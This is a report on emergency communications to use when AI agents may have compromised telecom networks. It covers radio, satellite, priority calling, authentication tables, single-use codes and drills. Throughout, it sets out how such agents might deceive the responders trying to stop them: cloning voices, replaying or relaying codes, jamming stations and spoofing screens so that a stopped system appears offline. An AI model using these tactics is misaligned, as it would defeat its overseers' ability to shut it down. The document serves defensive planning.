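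EPRI then proposed a permanent national system for control centres and other critical sites. It would combine satellite links, short-wave radio and a platform to join them, and run for weeks without outside power. According to an EPRI notice from May 2025, the design phase would take nine months and needed at least eight funders. A decision on whether to build anything would follow separately. EPRI's research list, *Telecommunications*, includes continuing work on black sky communications, but a working national network is still some way off.

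### Short-wave radio and SHARES

Short-wave radio, or *HF* for high frequency, can link two stations across a country with no equipment between them. The ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas that begins several dozen kilometres up, bends the signal back to earth. If the aerial sends the signal out at a low angle, it may come down more than a thousand kilometres away and miss everyone in between. To cover an area several hundred kilometres across, operators use a lower frequency and an aerial that sends the signal almost straight up.

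A radio needs only modest power. A typical 100-watt set draws about 250 watts while transmitting and 15 watts while listening. If the operator transmits a tenth of the time, the set averages 38.5 watts, or a little over 0.9 kilowatt-hours a day. A 12-volt, 100-amp-hour battery holds 1.2 kilowatt-hours, enough to run the set for about 31 hours at that rate. A busy hub that transmits a third of the time would need nearly two such batteries a day.

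The ionosphere is the least dependable part of a short-wave link. MacAlester (2020), in *Space weather effects on communications systems*, cites research on September 2017, when solar flares coincided with a series of Caribbean hurricanes and emergency operators reported critical effects on short-wave links used for disaster response. Data is also harder to send by short wave than speech. When EPRI and the utility Con Edison tried short-wave radio in Manhattan, voice worked fairly well, but data got through only in the laboratory.

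Short-wave radio is also easy to overhear. Hobbyists have connected receivers around the world to the internet, so an AI agent could listen without owning a radio. A hijacked transmitter could jam the frequency or send false messages. Encryption protects the contents of messages, but US amateur radio operators are not allowed to use it to hide what they say. An organisation that needs secrecy must therefore get another type of licence and check its terms before buying equipment.

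The United States already has a national short-wave network, SHARES (SHAred RESources). CISA's *SHARES Program Information* reports about 200 channels and more than 3,290 stations belonging to over 590 organisations. Members look up each other's frequencies in a handbook and can send at any hour without asking anyone to activate the network. If a station can't reach the recipient, other stations relay the message until one can.

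That makes more than 16 stations for every channel, and only some channels suit a given distance at a given hour. Membership is voluntary, so nobody may be listening at a station listed in the handbook. A relayed message is also handled by operators the sender may never have met.

The training slides in SHARES (2024) include a photograph that someone sent by short-wave email to explain why a local radio system had failed. But convenience can bring back the dependencies that people meant to avoid. CISA's *SHARES HF Working Group* lists groups for Winlink, an email service that works over radio, and for phone patches, which connect a radio to a telephone line. Winlink can work by radio alone, but it often passes messages through internet servers. Users need to know which path their message will take after the first radio hop.

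CISA's *SHARES FAQs* describe a network for government, critical infrastructure and large disaster-response organisations. *SHARES Registration Information* gives nuclear plants and hydroelectric dams as examples of critical infrastructure. CISA generally doesn't accept individual volunteers. An AI developer would have to ask CISA whether it qualified.

The network's support contract was due to end on 29 September 2026. HigherGov's *SHAred RESources (SHARES) Contingency Communications Program* (2026) reproduces a government forecast from June for a replacement contract running until September 2031. The replacement would cover radio support, databases and specialised work on electromagnetic pulses, so the government evidently intended to keep the network going, although it described the plan as early-stage.

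### Handheld radios, mesh and people

The frequencies that handheld radios use travel in roughly straight lines. On flat ground, two aerials at heights h₁ and h₂, in metres, can reach each other over about

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres

Two people holding radios 1.5 metres above the ground could therefore talk from 10 kilometres apart, though buildings often cut this to 1 or 2. A relay on a 100-metre mast could reach a handset 46 kilometres away, but it needs power and may be connected to a computer network. The radios should also work in *direct mode*, from handset to handset, so that losing the relay does not cut everyone off. The laptop used to program them should stay offline, since an intruder could use it to change frequencies or copy encryption keys.

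In a *mesh* radio network, small radios pass short texts from one to the next until they reach the recipient, without a central mast. If a message takes one second to send and needs three relays, it uses about four seconds of a shared frequency. A roll call of twelve organisations, with one message each, would take about 48 seconds, but a busy incident desk would soon fill the channel.

Many mesh radios use a mobile phone as their keyboard and screen. Someone who has hacked the phone can read messages before the radio encrypts them, so a radio with its own keyboard and screen is safer. Some mesh networks also have internet gateways, which their owners should turn off.

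In the United States, mesh radios commonly share the lower 900 MHz band with many electricity meters. An intruder who took over the meters might be able to use them as jammers on every street. The company NextNav has also asked the FCC to reallocate the band. A resolution at NARUC, the association of US state utility regulators, urges the FCC to refuse or, if it goes ahead, to keep priority for unlicensed low-power users.

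A courier is slow but can carry a lot of data. Someone who drives a one-terabyte disk for 90 minutes moves data at an average of about 1.5 gigabits per second, faster than many office connections. This makes a courier useful for sending clean software to rebuild a system. The disk could also carry the intruder, so the recipient should check it on an isolated computer, and short orders are safer on paper.

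Meeting in person is best for agreeing secrets and settling arguments. People need to choose a place and fixed hours beforehand, such as the fire station at noon and six. They should leave their phones at the office, because a phone can record the meeting and reveal where it took place.

### Why a priority call is not independent

The US government runs two services to help important calls get through crowded networks. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) gives the caller a card and a PIN for use on a landline. The Wireless Priority Service (WPS) covers individual mobile phones. CISA's *Priority Telecommunications Services (PTS)* (2024) explains that both give calls priority on commercial networks, and that GETS also works with some satellite phones.

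Call priority helps after an earthquake, when too many people are calling at once, but not when the network has stopped. During the Rogers outage, the network's core was down, so it could not move any call to the front of the queue.

Government testers reached a similar conclusion about intruders when they tested the newest part of the programme, which extends priority to wired calls over internet-based networks. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that they judged it effective and suitable but "not cyber resilient", because it is an extension of the carriers' networks, which are open to attack. CISA officials said they had difficulty getting enough information about the carriers' security. They have added contract terms requiring the three major carriers to hold a cyber exercise and attest to their protections.

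Spies have already entered networks of the kind that carry GETS and WPS priority calls. Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state espionage group, had got into at least nine US telephone and internet companies. The copy of his testimony published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank (FDD, 2026), lists AT&T among them. AT&T (2024) announced that it had won a ten-year contract to provide GETS and WPS. Nothing in the testimony indicates that the spies touched these priority services.

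Priority calling could help an intruder, since a phone that receives priority probably belongs to someone important. The caller's own device is another weak point. According to CISA (2023), the official dialling app stores the user's GETS PIN and can access the phone's contacts and recent calls.

Both services were still operating in 2026, but with gaps. GAO reports that CISA let a contract lapse and lost service with 16 regional carriers. Officials said this meant priority calls would no longer be available in rural areas, including in Puerto Rico, Hawaii and Alaska. CISA was working on a new contract. It also cut back its plans for priority data and video to start with 5G signalling and voice, which it aims to deploy with three major carriers by 2030.

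### CATALINK, a proposed link between governments

Governments need a different kind of channel, because neither side will want to trust equipment that the other built. DVIDS (2026), a US military media service, reports that a defence agency still maintains the hotline between Washington and Moscow. But the hotline connects only those two countries, and players in RAND's exercises also wanted a line to Beijing.

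CATALINK is a proposal for a text-only crisis link between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes three parts:

1. A leader types a message on the Puck, a simple device for this purpose alone, which is meant to deliver it within minutes.
2. The Broker chooses a route.
3. The message travels over one of several networks. One of them would be a permanent worldwide mesh that uses several kinds of radio channel.

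The mesh should keep working without power grids, mobile networks, the internet or undersea cables, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *New Video Narrated by Rose Gottemoeller Spotlights “CATALINK”* (2025). Anyone can inspect the code, and each country would build its own devices using suppliers it trusts. The designers also want mathematical proofs that the hardware and software do what they should.

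Sending only text keeps the device simple and avoids cloned voices, though someone who steals a Puck or its keys can still forge a text. Proofs can rule out many programming errors but not tampering by a dishonest factory. The political problem of getting countries to join seems harder than the technical ones, since the link is useful only to countries that have joined.

The Institute for Security and Technology held a workshop on crisis communications in Geneva in February 2026, announced in *Reinvigorating Crisis Communications in an Era of Emerging Technologies* (2026). By May, CATALINK had prototype code and backing from the Swiss and German foreign ministries, but it was still looking for state supporters, so no government can plan to use it in a crisis yet.

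### Reaching the public

Broadcast radio is good for telling millions of people what to do, which is a different task from coordinating a dozen organisations. One transmitter can serve any number of listeners, who need only a cheap battery-powered radio and never have to transmit. The message is public, so secrecy doesn't matter. However, a forged message could do enormous harm, and listeners can't ask the station to confirm what they hear.

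In the United States, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System sends official alerts to phones, radio, television and the internet. Much of it depends on software, and the Government Accountability Office reports that the part that routes alerts has moved to a cloud service. A separate group of specially equipped radio stations lets the president reach the country's broadcasters. The government is modernising these stations, but officials expected to finish only in September 2029, nearly three years later than planned. By then, they also aim to have electromagnetic pulse protection at the stations that directly cover 90 per cent of the population. The programme manager's post was vacant in September 2025.

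Small stations also matter because some pass alerts to other broadcasters. WHYY's *After Trump and Congress spending cuts, public media stations wait on money* describes KVPR in California, one of two lead stations that do this across six counties. KVPR already owned a backup transmitter, but the government froze the grant to install it. The station's president said a wildfire at the main site could put KVPR off the air for months.

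A broadcaster should be able to go on air without the internet, using a microphone at the transmitter, its own generator and a script on paper. CISA, the FBI and foreign partners have issued guidance that helps with the script, as Edwards (2026) reported in September in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications*. According to SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms*, the guidance recommends starting with what has failed, what people will notice and, if known, the cause, without speculating. The script should avoid phrases such as "service degradation". During an AI emergency, it should also say when the next broadcast will be, so that listeners have a reason to doubt an instruction that arrives by text message before then.

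### Channels for the twelve organisations

Suppose that the twelve organisations from the earlier example are all within 90 minutes' drive of the national response desk. Everyone keeps their ordinary phones, with priority calling where it is available, for everyday outages. The other channels are for when those phones fail or nobody trusts them:

| Channel | Who has it | Reason | What it would not survive |
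|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite phones that call each other directly by satellite number | The desk, grid control centre, developers, data centres and telecom operators | Fast enough for ten-minute decisions during an outage | An intruder in the satellite company, jamming, or a phone left switched off indoors |
| Short-wave radio, with two circuits | All twelve | Covers the region with no company in between | A strong solar flare, a powerful jammer, or an untrained operator |
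| The grid operator's own telephone network | The grid control centre, data centres and desk | Data centres need the grid's agreement before they disconnect | An intruder in the grid operator's network, or flat batteries |
| Handheld radios in direct mode | Staff within each site | Carry an order from the radio room to the person at the switch | Distance, thick walls, or a nearby jammer |
| Courier and agreed meeting places | All twelve | Carry secrets, long documents and clean software without a network | Blocked roads, or any decision needed within three hours |
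| Broadcast radio | The broadcaster, for the public | Reaches everyone with a battery radio | Loss of the transmitter, or a forged text that staff accept |

In an ordinary outage, staff would use the satellite phones first. If AI agents might be inside telecom or satellite companies, staff should skip the satellite phones and go straight to short-wave radio. The two telecom operators should do the same, and should keep their radios away from any computer on their own networks. The twelve can divide the two circuits between them as in the earlier traffic example.

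Orders and plans need encryption on the short-wave circuits. The roll call can go out in plain speech, although a listener would then learn who is taking part.

Mesh radio is less useful to the twelve because small sets would need many relays to cover a 90-minute drive. If the hospital, water utility and desk were in the same town, a mesh could carry their roll call and free up time on the main circuit. Copper suits even shorter links here. A private wire would be worth laying between two buildings on a data-centre site, but it makes little sense to design a new system around exchange lines that may soon disappear.

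Short-wave radio signals bend back from the ionosphere and satellite phone signals pass through it, so a severe solar storm could disrupt both at once. An equipment list would not show this shared dependency. The grid control centre, data centres and desk would still have the grid's telephone network, but the water utility and hospital would have only couriers. A courier is adequate for a fuel request with a four-hour limit if the courier leaves at once and carries the supplier's order form, which avoids a second trip.

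## Checking who is speaking when voices and accounts can be faked

A fallback channel can be fully independent of the primary network and still carry a forged order. Someone who steals a radio, learns the number of a conference call or hijacks a transmitter can pose as a colleague. The others may be less careful than usual because they think the fallback channel is safe.

Criminals have already infiltrated the internal communications of companies they had broken into. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), an advisory co-written with Canadian, Australian and British agencies, describes a group that steals data from large companies and extorts them. Its members search the victim's email, Slack and Teams for discussion of the intrusion. They also "frequently join incident remediation and response calls and teleconferences", probably to learn how the security team is hunting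 them and to find new ways in. Sometimes they create a new identity inside the company and back it up with fake social media profiles, so a colleague who looks up the unfamiliar name will find a plausible person.

An intruder on a call may never speak. The host of a conference call can compare the number of connected lines with a roll call of names, and disconnect any line that nobody answers for. Nobody can count the listeners on a radio circuit, so only encryption helps there. If the intruder does speak, most people will judge who is speaking by the voice.

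### How well people recognise a cloned voice

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recordings of each. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips came from the same person, without mentioning that some voices might be artificial. The median listener judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person 83 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for two genuine clips of one speaker and 11 per cent for clips of two different people with similar voices.

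Clones did worse in a larger experiment. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker in 59 per cent of judgements, but they accepted a second genuine recording of the same speaker in only 69 per cent. They mistook a different speaker for the real one in 26 per cent. In both experiments, listeners accepted clones roughly 85 per cent as often as they accepted the real person.

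People who are warned about fakes begin to doubt real voices too. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners to label single clips as real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly labelled 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports similar results from an online game with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. Players caught 71 per cent of all fakes, but only 61 per cent of those from commercial systems. They recognised 64 per cent of the genuine clips as real, down from 73 per cent in a comparable game in 2021.

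If 10 of every 1,000 calls to the national response desk came from voice clones, and staff did as well as those players did against commercial systems, they would catch six clones and wrongly doubt about 355 genuine callers. Half the clips in the game were fake, so staff who expect few fakes would probably doubt fewer callers and miss more clones. Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5 per cent of the time. If it were equally accurate on real and fake calls, it would catch nine or ten clones and wrongly flag 54 genuine callers. Müller and Choong note that such detectors do worse on unfamiliar speech systems. A detector is also another computer to protect.

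Knowing the speaker may not help listeners much in detecting a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera et al., 2026) reviews 12 listening studies. In one, participants identified a clone of a professor they knew in only 37 per cent of cases. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) reports that listeners often recognised whose voice a clone imitated, and notes that people can recognise a speaker without being able to tell that the voice is synthetic.

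A listener's confidence is also a poor guide to whether a voice is real. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 scam-call clips, half of them AI-generated. They were right 37.5 per cent of the time and often fairly sure of their wrong answers. The sample was tiny, and the voices were generic rather than clones of real people.

These experiments used recordings, and in a live conversation a listener could ask questions. But a short-wave circuit removes much of the detail that might give a clone away. Gohsen and colleagues tested 30 people and found that a light mental task did not generally make detection worse, but running a response desk at three in the morning is more demanding.

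NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), forbids login systems from identifying people by voice. Response staff would also do well not to accept a familiar voice as any proof of identity.

### Calling back

Staff who receive a doubtful call can hang up and ring the person the caller claimed to be, using the number on the paper contact sheet. They should ignore any number the caller gave or the phone displayed. This defeats a cloned voice and a faked caller number, because the forger doesn't control where the second call goes. It also alerts the real colleague that someone is using their name.

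Calling back fails if the intruder controls the number. According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider has persuaded mobile carriers to transfer victims' numbers to its own SIM cards. NIST restricts using the telephone network for proving identity and advises checking first for warning signs such as a recent SIM change. AI agents inside a telecom operator could redirect the call themselves, without having to persuade anyone.

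For that reason, the second call should use a different communications system from the first. If an order arrives by satellite phone, the data centre can check it by radio. But people on a shared radio circuit have no numbers to ring, so they need an *authenticator*, a secret agreed in advance that lets one person prove their identity to another.

### Printed tables and the odds of a lucky guess

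The US Army has long taught radio operators to challenge each other using a printed table of letters that both hold. The challenger picks two letters at random. The other operator finds the row for the first letter, moves along it to the second, and replies with the letter directly below. In the example in *Authentication Table*, a page from an Army course, the challenge is "Charlie X-ray" and the reply is "India". If the reply takes more than 15 seconds, the challenger issues a new challenge.

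A one-letter reply is quick, but an intruder without the table will guess it once in 26 tries. If there are N equally likely replies and the intruder gets k tries, each at a fresh challenge, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ

This is close to k/N when k is much smaller than N.

| Reply | Possible replies | Chance with one try | Chance with ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 26 | 3.8% | 32% |
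| Three digits | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Four letters | 456,976 | 0.0002% | 0.002% |
| Six digits | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

The tries add up across a network. An agent that gets ten tries at each of the twelve organisations has 120 in all. With three-digit replies, it has an 11 per cent chance of deceiving at least one organisation, compared with about one in 3,800 with four-letter replies.

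NIST requires printed codes to have at least six digits and allows at most 100 failures in a row before the code list stops working. That limits a guesser's chance of success to about one in 10,000. The twelve could allow only three failures, but then an intruder could fail three times on purpose and lock out the hospital. It would be safer for a third failure to trigger a check over another channel.

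Instead of guessing, an intruder can record a correct reply and use it when the same challenge comes up again, which is called a *replay*. A table with 26 rows and 26 columns has 676 challenges, so someone who has overheard the replies to 68 of them can answer about one in ten later challenges. Both operators should therefore cross out each challenge after using it. If either hears a crossed-out challenge again, someone has made a mistake or an intruder is on the circuit.

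Crossing out used replies does not stop a *relay*, in which the intruder immediately passes on a fresh one. Suppose an agent calls the desk posing as the hospital and calls the hospital posing as the desk. When the desk issues a challenge, the agent repeats it to the hospital and passes the hospital's answer back to the desk. NIST warns that codes people type or read out are always vulnerable to relays.

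Army procedure helps here because the person who receives a call makes the first challenge. The desk and the hospital would each wait for the agent to answer its challenge, and the agent could answer neither. But if the hospital had really called the desk and the agent controlled the line between them, the agent could let them authenticate each other and then change what they said next. A correct reply proves only that somebody with the table is on the line at that moment, so it doesn't protect the rest of the conversation.

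### Single-use codes

When the desk has to give an order to stations that can't reply, or read one order to every station at once, it can end the order with the next unused code on a printed list. Every station holds the same list and crosses out each code after hearing it, so stations will reject a recording of the order if someone plays it later. One combined order an hour uses 336 codes in two weeks, which fit on a few sheets of paper.

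An intruder can still exploit a code that one station has missed. Agents might jam the water utility's receiver while the desk reads order 14, pick up the code from a receiver elsewhere, and then send the utility a false order 14 with the right code. Acknowledgements reduce the risk, since the desk will notice that the utility hasn't confirmed and call it. Printing an hour of use beside each code also limits how long a stolen code will work.

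If all twelve hold the same list of codes, its security depends on the most careless office. Anyone who copies the list at the broadcaster can impersonate the desk to the two telecom operators. Giving each organisation a separate list would prevent this, but the desk would then have to read out eleven codes after a general order. The twelve also need a routine for replacing lost or expired lists.

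### Message authentication with a shared key

Table replies and single-use codes vouch for the sender but are not tied to the words of the order. *Message authentication* is. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which is a long random number, and each has a small program that combines the key with the exact text to produce a short tag. It works like this:

1. The sender types in the order with its number and the time, and the program produces a tag of, say, eight digits.
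2. The sender reads out the order and then the tag.
3. The receiver types in what they heard and runs the same program with the same key.
4. If the two tags match, the receiver accepts the order. If they differ, the receiver asks for a repeat.

If an intruder changes "do not reconnect" to "reconnect", the tags will almost certainly differ. Without the key, the intruder has one chance in 100 million of guessing the right tag. Replaying an old order fails too, because the receiver has already seen its number.

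An authentication tag leaves the order readable, so this method suits circuits where encryption is impractical or the licence forbids it. Feinstein (1986) described a design for amateur packet radio, in which an operator controlled a remote switch over a channel that anybody nearby could use. It was meant to identify the operator and the switch to each other and to reject false or altered commands quickly. On a voice circuit, the sender and receiver need a fixed form for orders, because the tags won't match if they type even one word differently.

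The method cannot show which holder of a key sent a message. If all twelve share one key, any of them can forge an order from the desk. A separate key for each of the 21 links in the network with a standby hub prevents this, but a general order then needs eleven tags, which take nearly two minutes to read at ten seconds each.

A *digital signature* avoids the problem. The desk signs with a private key that nobody else has, and the others check the signature with a public key that cannot produce one. Signatures are too long to read out comfortably, so they are better sent as radio data or carried on a courier's disk. Both methods need a computer at each end that has never been on a suspect network, since whoever controls the sender's computer can authenticate any message.

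### Two-person confirmation

An order that would be hard to undo can require codes from two officials. The two sets should be kept in different places, because an intruder who opened a safe holding both could forge the order.

The second official should write out the order independently and then read a code from their own list, rather than just approve the order. According to the FBI and CISA, the hacking group Scattered Spider sent employees one login prompt after another until somebody pressed "Accept". NIST no longer allows a method in which users only compare two codes and approve, because they tend to approve without comparing.

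Sending an order to stop an AI system and hearing the confirmation could already take eight minutes on the shared radio circuit, and the limit is ten. A separate message from a second official would add at least two minutes. Two officials at the same desk could read their codes in a single message, but people who share a room also tend to share a briefing, so the same false report could convince them both.

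### Exchanging the secrets in person

Every table, code list and shared key has to reach its users without the intruder seeing it. NIST allows delivery in person, by post or through a secure online session. A planner who expects agents inside the networks should rule out the online session, and for the most important codes the post as well. The twelve could exchange theirs at a meeting:

1. Generate the codes with an offline computer or ten-sided dice. People who make up their own codes repeat favourites and use dates.
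2. Print them on a printer with no network connection and no other users, because some printers keep copies.
3. Have someone who has worked with each representative confirm in the room who they are. An identity card and an online profile would not be enough against a group that invents employees.
4. Hand over the codes in numbered, sealed envelopes, and have each representative sign for them.
5. Keep phones and cameras out of the room, and store the envelopes where two people have to be present to open them.

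One meeting is also much quicker than separate visits. If the desk sent someone to each of the other eleven organisations, up to 90 minutes away, the round trips alone could take 33 hours.

An intruder with access only to the network cannot see secrets exchanged on paper in sealed envelopes, unless somebody later scans them. The envelopes do not protect against a burglar, a bribed employee or a cleaner who photographs the contents. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened an envelope, but this helps only if someone else checks the seal before the next emergency.

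### When a genuine person is wrong

An authenticator proves that the sender holds a secret, but it can't show whether what the sender believes is true. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider called help desks to find out what they would ask, then talked the staff into resetting passwords. It also persuaded employees to read out their one-time codes. These staff and employees were who they said they were, so they would have passed any identity check.

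In an AI emergency, a duty officer at a data centre might report in good faith that a suspect system has stopped, because her screen shows it as offline. If the agents control the screen, her report is false even though she gave the correct code. The head of the desk could make a similar mistake by reading out an order that an AI assistant drafted from altered reports, and longer codes would not prevent either mistake.

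Direct observation gives some protection. Senders can state on the report form whether they saw the event themselves, heard about it from someone, or read it on a screen. "I pulled out the cable and the fans stopped" is much better evidence than "the console shows it as offline". The desk can also look for a physical effect elsewhere. A data centre that has switched off 40 megawatts of computers should be drawing about 40 megawatts less from the grid, and an engineer can check this on a meter at the substation. The meter would not show which system had stopped, or whether a copy had already moved to another site.

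A second report helps if it comes from a separate source. Two people who read the same dashboard will probably make the same mistake, and five organisations that repeat the same AI-written summary count as one source. The desk therefore has to ask each person where the information came from and trace it back to its origin.

The desk can write its orders by hand in a room without networked screens to keep AI-written text out of them. A receiver who is uneasy about an order can ask the sender to explain the reason for it without notes. This may expose a sender who is only reading aloud, but one who believes a false report will still explain the order well.

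Since some false orders will pass all these tests, the twelve should limit what a single message can make people do. *Preventive Electronic Counter-Countermeasures Techniques*, a chapter of an older US Army field manual, lists the occasions on which radio operators must authenticate. They include orders to move or change frequency, orders to start or break radio silence, the first call after a long gap, and any suspicion that an enemy is on the circuit. The twelve could go further and require more evidence for orders that would do more harm if they were false:

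| Message | Proof of who sent it | Evidence that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Open the fallback channel and listen | None | None, since a false alarm costs little |
| Report to the desk | Reply from the printed table | The sender states how they know |
| Stop a suspect AI system | The desk's single-use code | None beforehand; the desk reviews the order within an hour |
| Disconnect a data centre from the grid | The desk's single-use code | The grid control centre agrees, over a separate call |
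| Cut a public network | Codes from two officials | Two reports from separate sources |
| Restart a suspect system, or return to the primary network | Codes from two officials, and a tag on the text | An inspection on site, two reports from separate sources, and a wait of several hours |

Stopping an AI system requires less evidence than restarting it because the agents have the most to gain from a false all-clear. This makes it easier for a vandal to cause a stoppage, but the hourly review limits the damage.

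The twelve could also limit each stop order to one site, so that one deceived official cannot halt all three data centres with a single message. If each message takes two minutes, the rule would delay the third data centre's order by four minutes in a real attack. That delay is worth accepting if the planner fears a mistaken official with a valid code more than a swarm that can use the four minutes.

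## Testing the channels and drilling the people

Every radio, phone and code list in the twelve organisations' plan could work perfectly and the plan could still fail. A call may reach a radio room where nobody is on duty, or an order may reach someone who doesn't know whether she has the authority to carry it out. Planners need three kinds of check, because a pass in one is only weak evidence about the others:

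- An *equipment test* covers one device at one site. Staff run the radio on its battery with the mains off, or start the generator and let it carry the load.
- A *link test* covers the whole path between two users. Someone at the hospital finds the desk on the paper contact sheet, calls it with the primary network disconnected, answers an authenticator challenge and sends a short message, which the desk reads back.
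- A *drill* covers people. They hear about a situation over the channel, decide what to do and send the orders.

Wakefield and colleagues found that poor training contributed to the failed three-way radio call in EPRI's 2019 trial. In an April 2022 drill, the US Department of Energy asked energy companies and officials to reach each other without landline or mobile voice calls. They succeeded with several backup systems, in some cases after only 24 hours' notice. The department's *Clear Path X Exercise Series After Action Report* (2024) also lists users' skill as something to improve, along with contact rosters and troubleshooting guides for when no expert is available. More satellite phones would not have fixed these problems. The drill's rules also allowed text messages from mobile phones, which would fail along with the mobile network.

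### Test intervals on the North American grid

Grid standards require all three kinds of check, at very different intervals:

| Check | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|
| Test of an alternative voice link | Once each calendar month |
| Test of a black-start generator | Once every three calendar years |
| Check of the restoration plan, by simulation, testing or analysis of real events | Once every five years |
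| Restoration training for control room operators | Every year |
| Restoration training for black-start plant crews, and for field crews with unusual switching tasks | Two hours every two calendar years |
| Restoration drills | Two a year for each reliability coordinator |

The voice rule comes from *COM-001-3 Communications* and applies to reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities. After a failed test, they have two hours to begin a repair or designate a replacement, but no deadline for finishing the repair. If their everyday link fails for half an hour or more, they must notify the organisations at the other end within an hour of detecting the failure. Power stations and distribution companies aren't required to have an alternative link, so the testing requirement doesn't apply to them.

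COM-001-3 does not define a successful test, so calling a colleague who always answers and asking "can you hear me?" would probably count. The rule would also allow 61 days between tests, if one took place on 1 July and the next on 31 August.

The generator tests and the training rules come from EOP-005-3 (*System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*). A plant's crew has to start the unit without help from the grid and then energise a *bus*, the heavy conductor to which a station's lines connect. If the crew can't energise a bus during the test, it may instead confirm that the unit could do so, for example by checking the circuit that closes the breaker. The test doesn't require sending power along the cranking path or starting the next power station, so it is closer to an equipment test than a link test. A plant must tell the transmission operator within 24 hours of any known change that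 affects its part in the plan, but EOP-005-3 sets no deadline for repairs.

A companion standard, EOP-006-3, covers the drills and also requires coordinators to invite each transmission operator at least once every two calendar years. EOP-005-3 requires transmission and generator operators to take part when asked.

The twelve organisations could copy the monthly link test and the two-hour rule. They should also set a deadline for finishing repairs, such as one week, and retest the link once it is repaired.

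### How much twelve passes prove

Suppose the link between the desk and the hospital passes its monthly test twelve times in a row. If a link fails in a share p of attempts, at random, it will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that n straight passes still allow at 95 per cent confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Twelve straight passes rule out only failure rates above 22 per cent, because a link that failed 22 per cent of calls would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing every monthly test for a year. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 per cent takes 59 straight passes, or almost five years of monthly tests. COM-001-3 requires organisations to keep written records for only the latest twelve months, so an auditor may see just twelve results for a link.

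Combining results from several links can hide an unreliable one. The twelve organisations have 21 links, so monthly tests produce 252 results a year. If all 252 are passes, the average failure rate is probably below 1.2 per cent. But the average would also be about 1 per cent if 20 links were perfect and one, possibly the hospital's, failed 22 per cent of the time.

Testing also limits how long a fault can stay hidden. Nobody notices a broken fallback link until someone tries to use it. If such faults arise at random at a rate of λ a year, and staff test the link every T years and repair it at once, it is dead for this share of the time:

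1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

For a fault that arises once in two years on average, λ is 0.5:

| Time between tests | Share of the time the link is dead |
|---|---|
| One week | 0.5% |
| One month | 2% |
| Three months | 6% |
| One year | 21% |
| Three years | 48% |

Slow repairs add to this. Waiting two weeks for a spare part each time would add nearly two percentage points, doubling the figure for monthly tests.

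A quick test will also miss some faults, such as a battery that lasts only ten minutes. Suppose the monthly test catches four faults in five, and a yearly full trial catches the rest. The link is then dead 6.4 per cent of the time, and about three quarters of that comes from the faults the quick test misses. Running the quick test weekly would cut the figure to 5.2 per cent, but adding a second full trial each year instead would cut it to 4.1 per cent, so the extra trial would be the better use of the staff's time.

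An intruder can keep a broken link undetected for longer than these averages by breaking it the day after a test. If the test is always on the first Monday of the month, the intruder has about four weeks before the next one. Extra tests at unpredictable times make this tactic less reliable.

### What large exercises have found

NERC runs GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America, every two years. More than 370 organisations took part on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). A tabletop exercise followed on 20 November. Beforehand, the SANS Institute listed communications among what this eighth GridEx was meant to validate.

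NERC published its lessons on 2 March 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026). On communications, it recommended that reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which power company chiefs work with government, improve their processes so that they can keep coordinating in a large emergency. The recommendation is about procedures, not particular phones or radios.

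Participants in earlier rounds found much the same. In 2021, they found that communications were "severely strained" and could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*. The recommendations after the 2023 round included evaluating other technologies for the voice calls operators need to run the grid, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association.

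Wakefield and colleagues report that more than 60 per cent of the recommendations from the 2019, 2021 and 2023 rounds concerned communication. The figure does not measure how many calls failed, and the designers may have made each scenario harder than the last.

Europe's main government exercise, Cyber Europe, took place on 10 and 11 June 2026 with more than 5,000 participants. *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes a scenario in which simultaneous attacks halted cargo, froze cross-border trains and hit ticketing services with ransomware. Participants had to get the right information to the right people across borders, and for the first time they practised calling on the EU's reserve of private incident responders.

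The Swiss NCSC said in *"Cyber Europe 2026" exercise* (2026) that the exercise confirmed that existing processes for cross-border incidents work, but it said this before the detailed analysis and before ENISA's after-action reports were available. ENISA's outline of the scenario mentions no attack on the players' own communications, so success in the exercise would be weak evidence that fallback channels work.

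Two smaller American drills in 2026 came closer to simulating the problem. On 8 July, the US Environmental Protection Agency held "A Day without SCADA", in which water utilities practised working with telephone and internet services down or unreliable (EPA, 2026). It was a two-hour webinar, so utilities needed the internet to attend.

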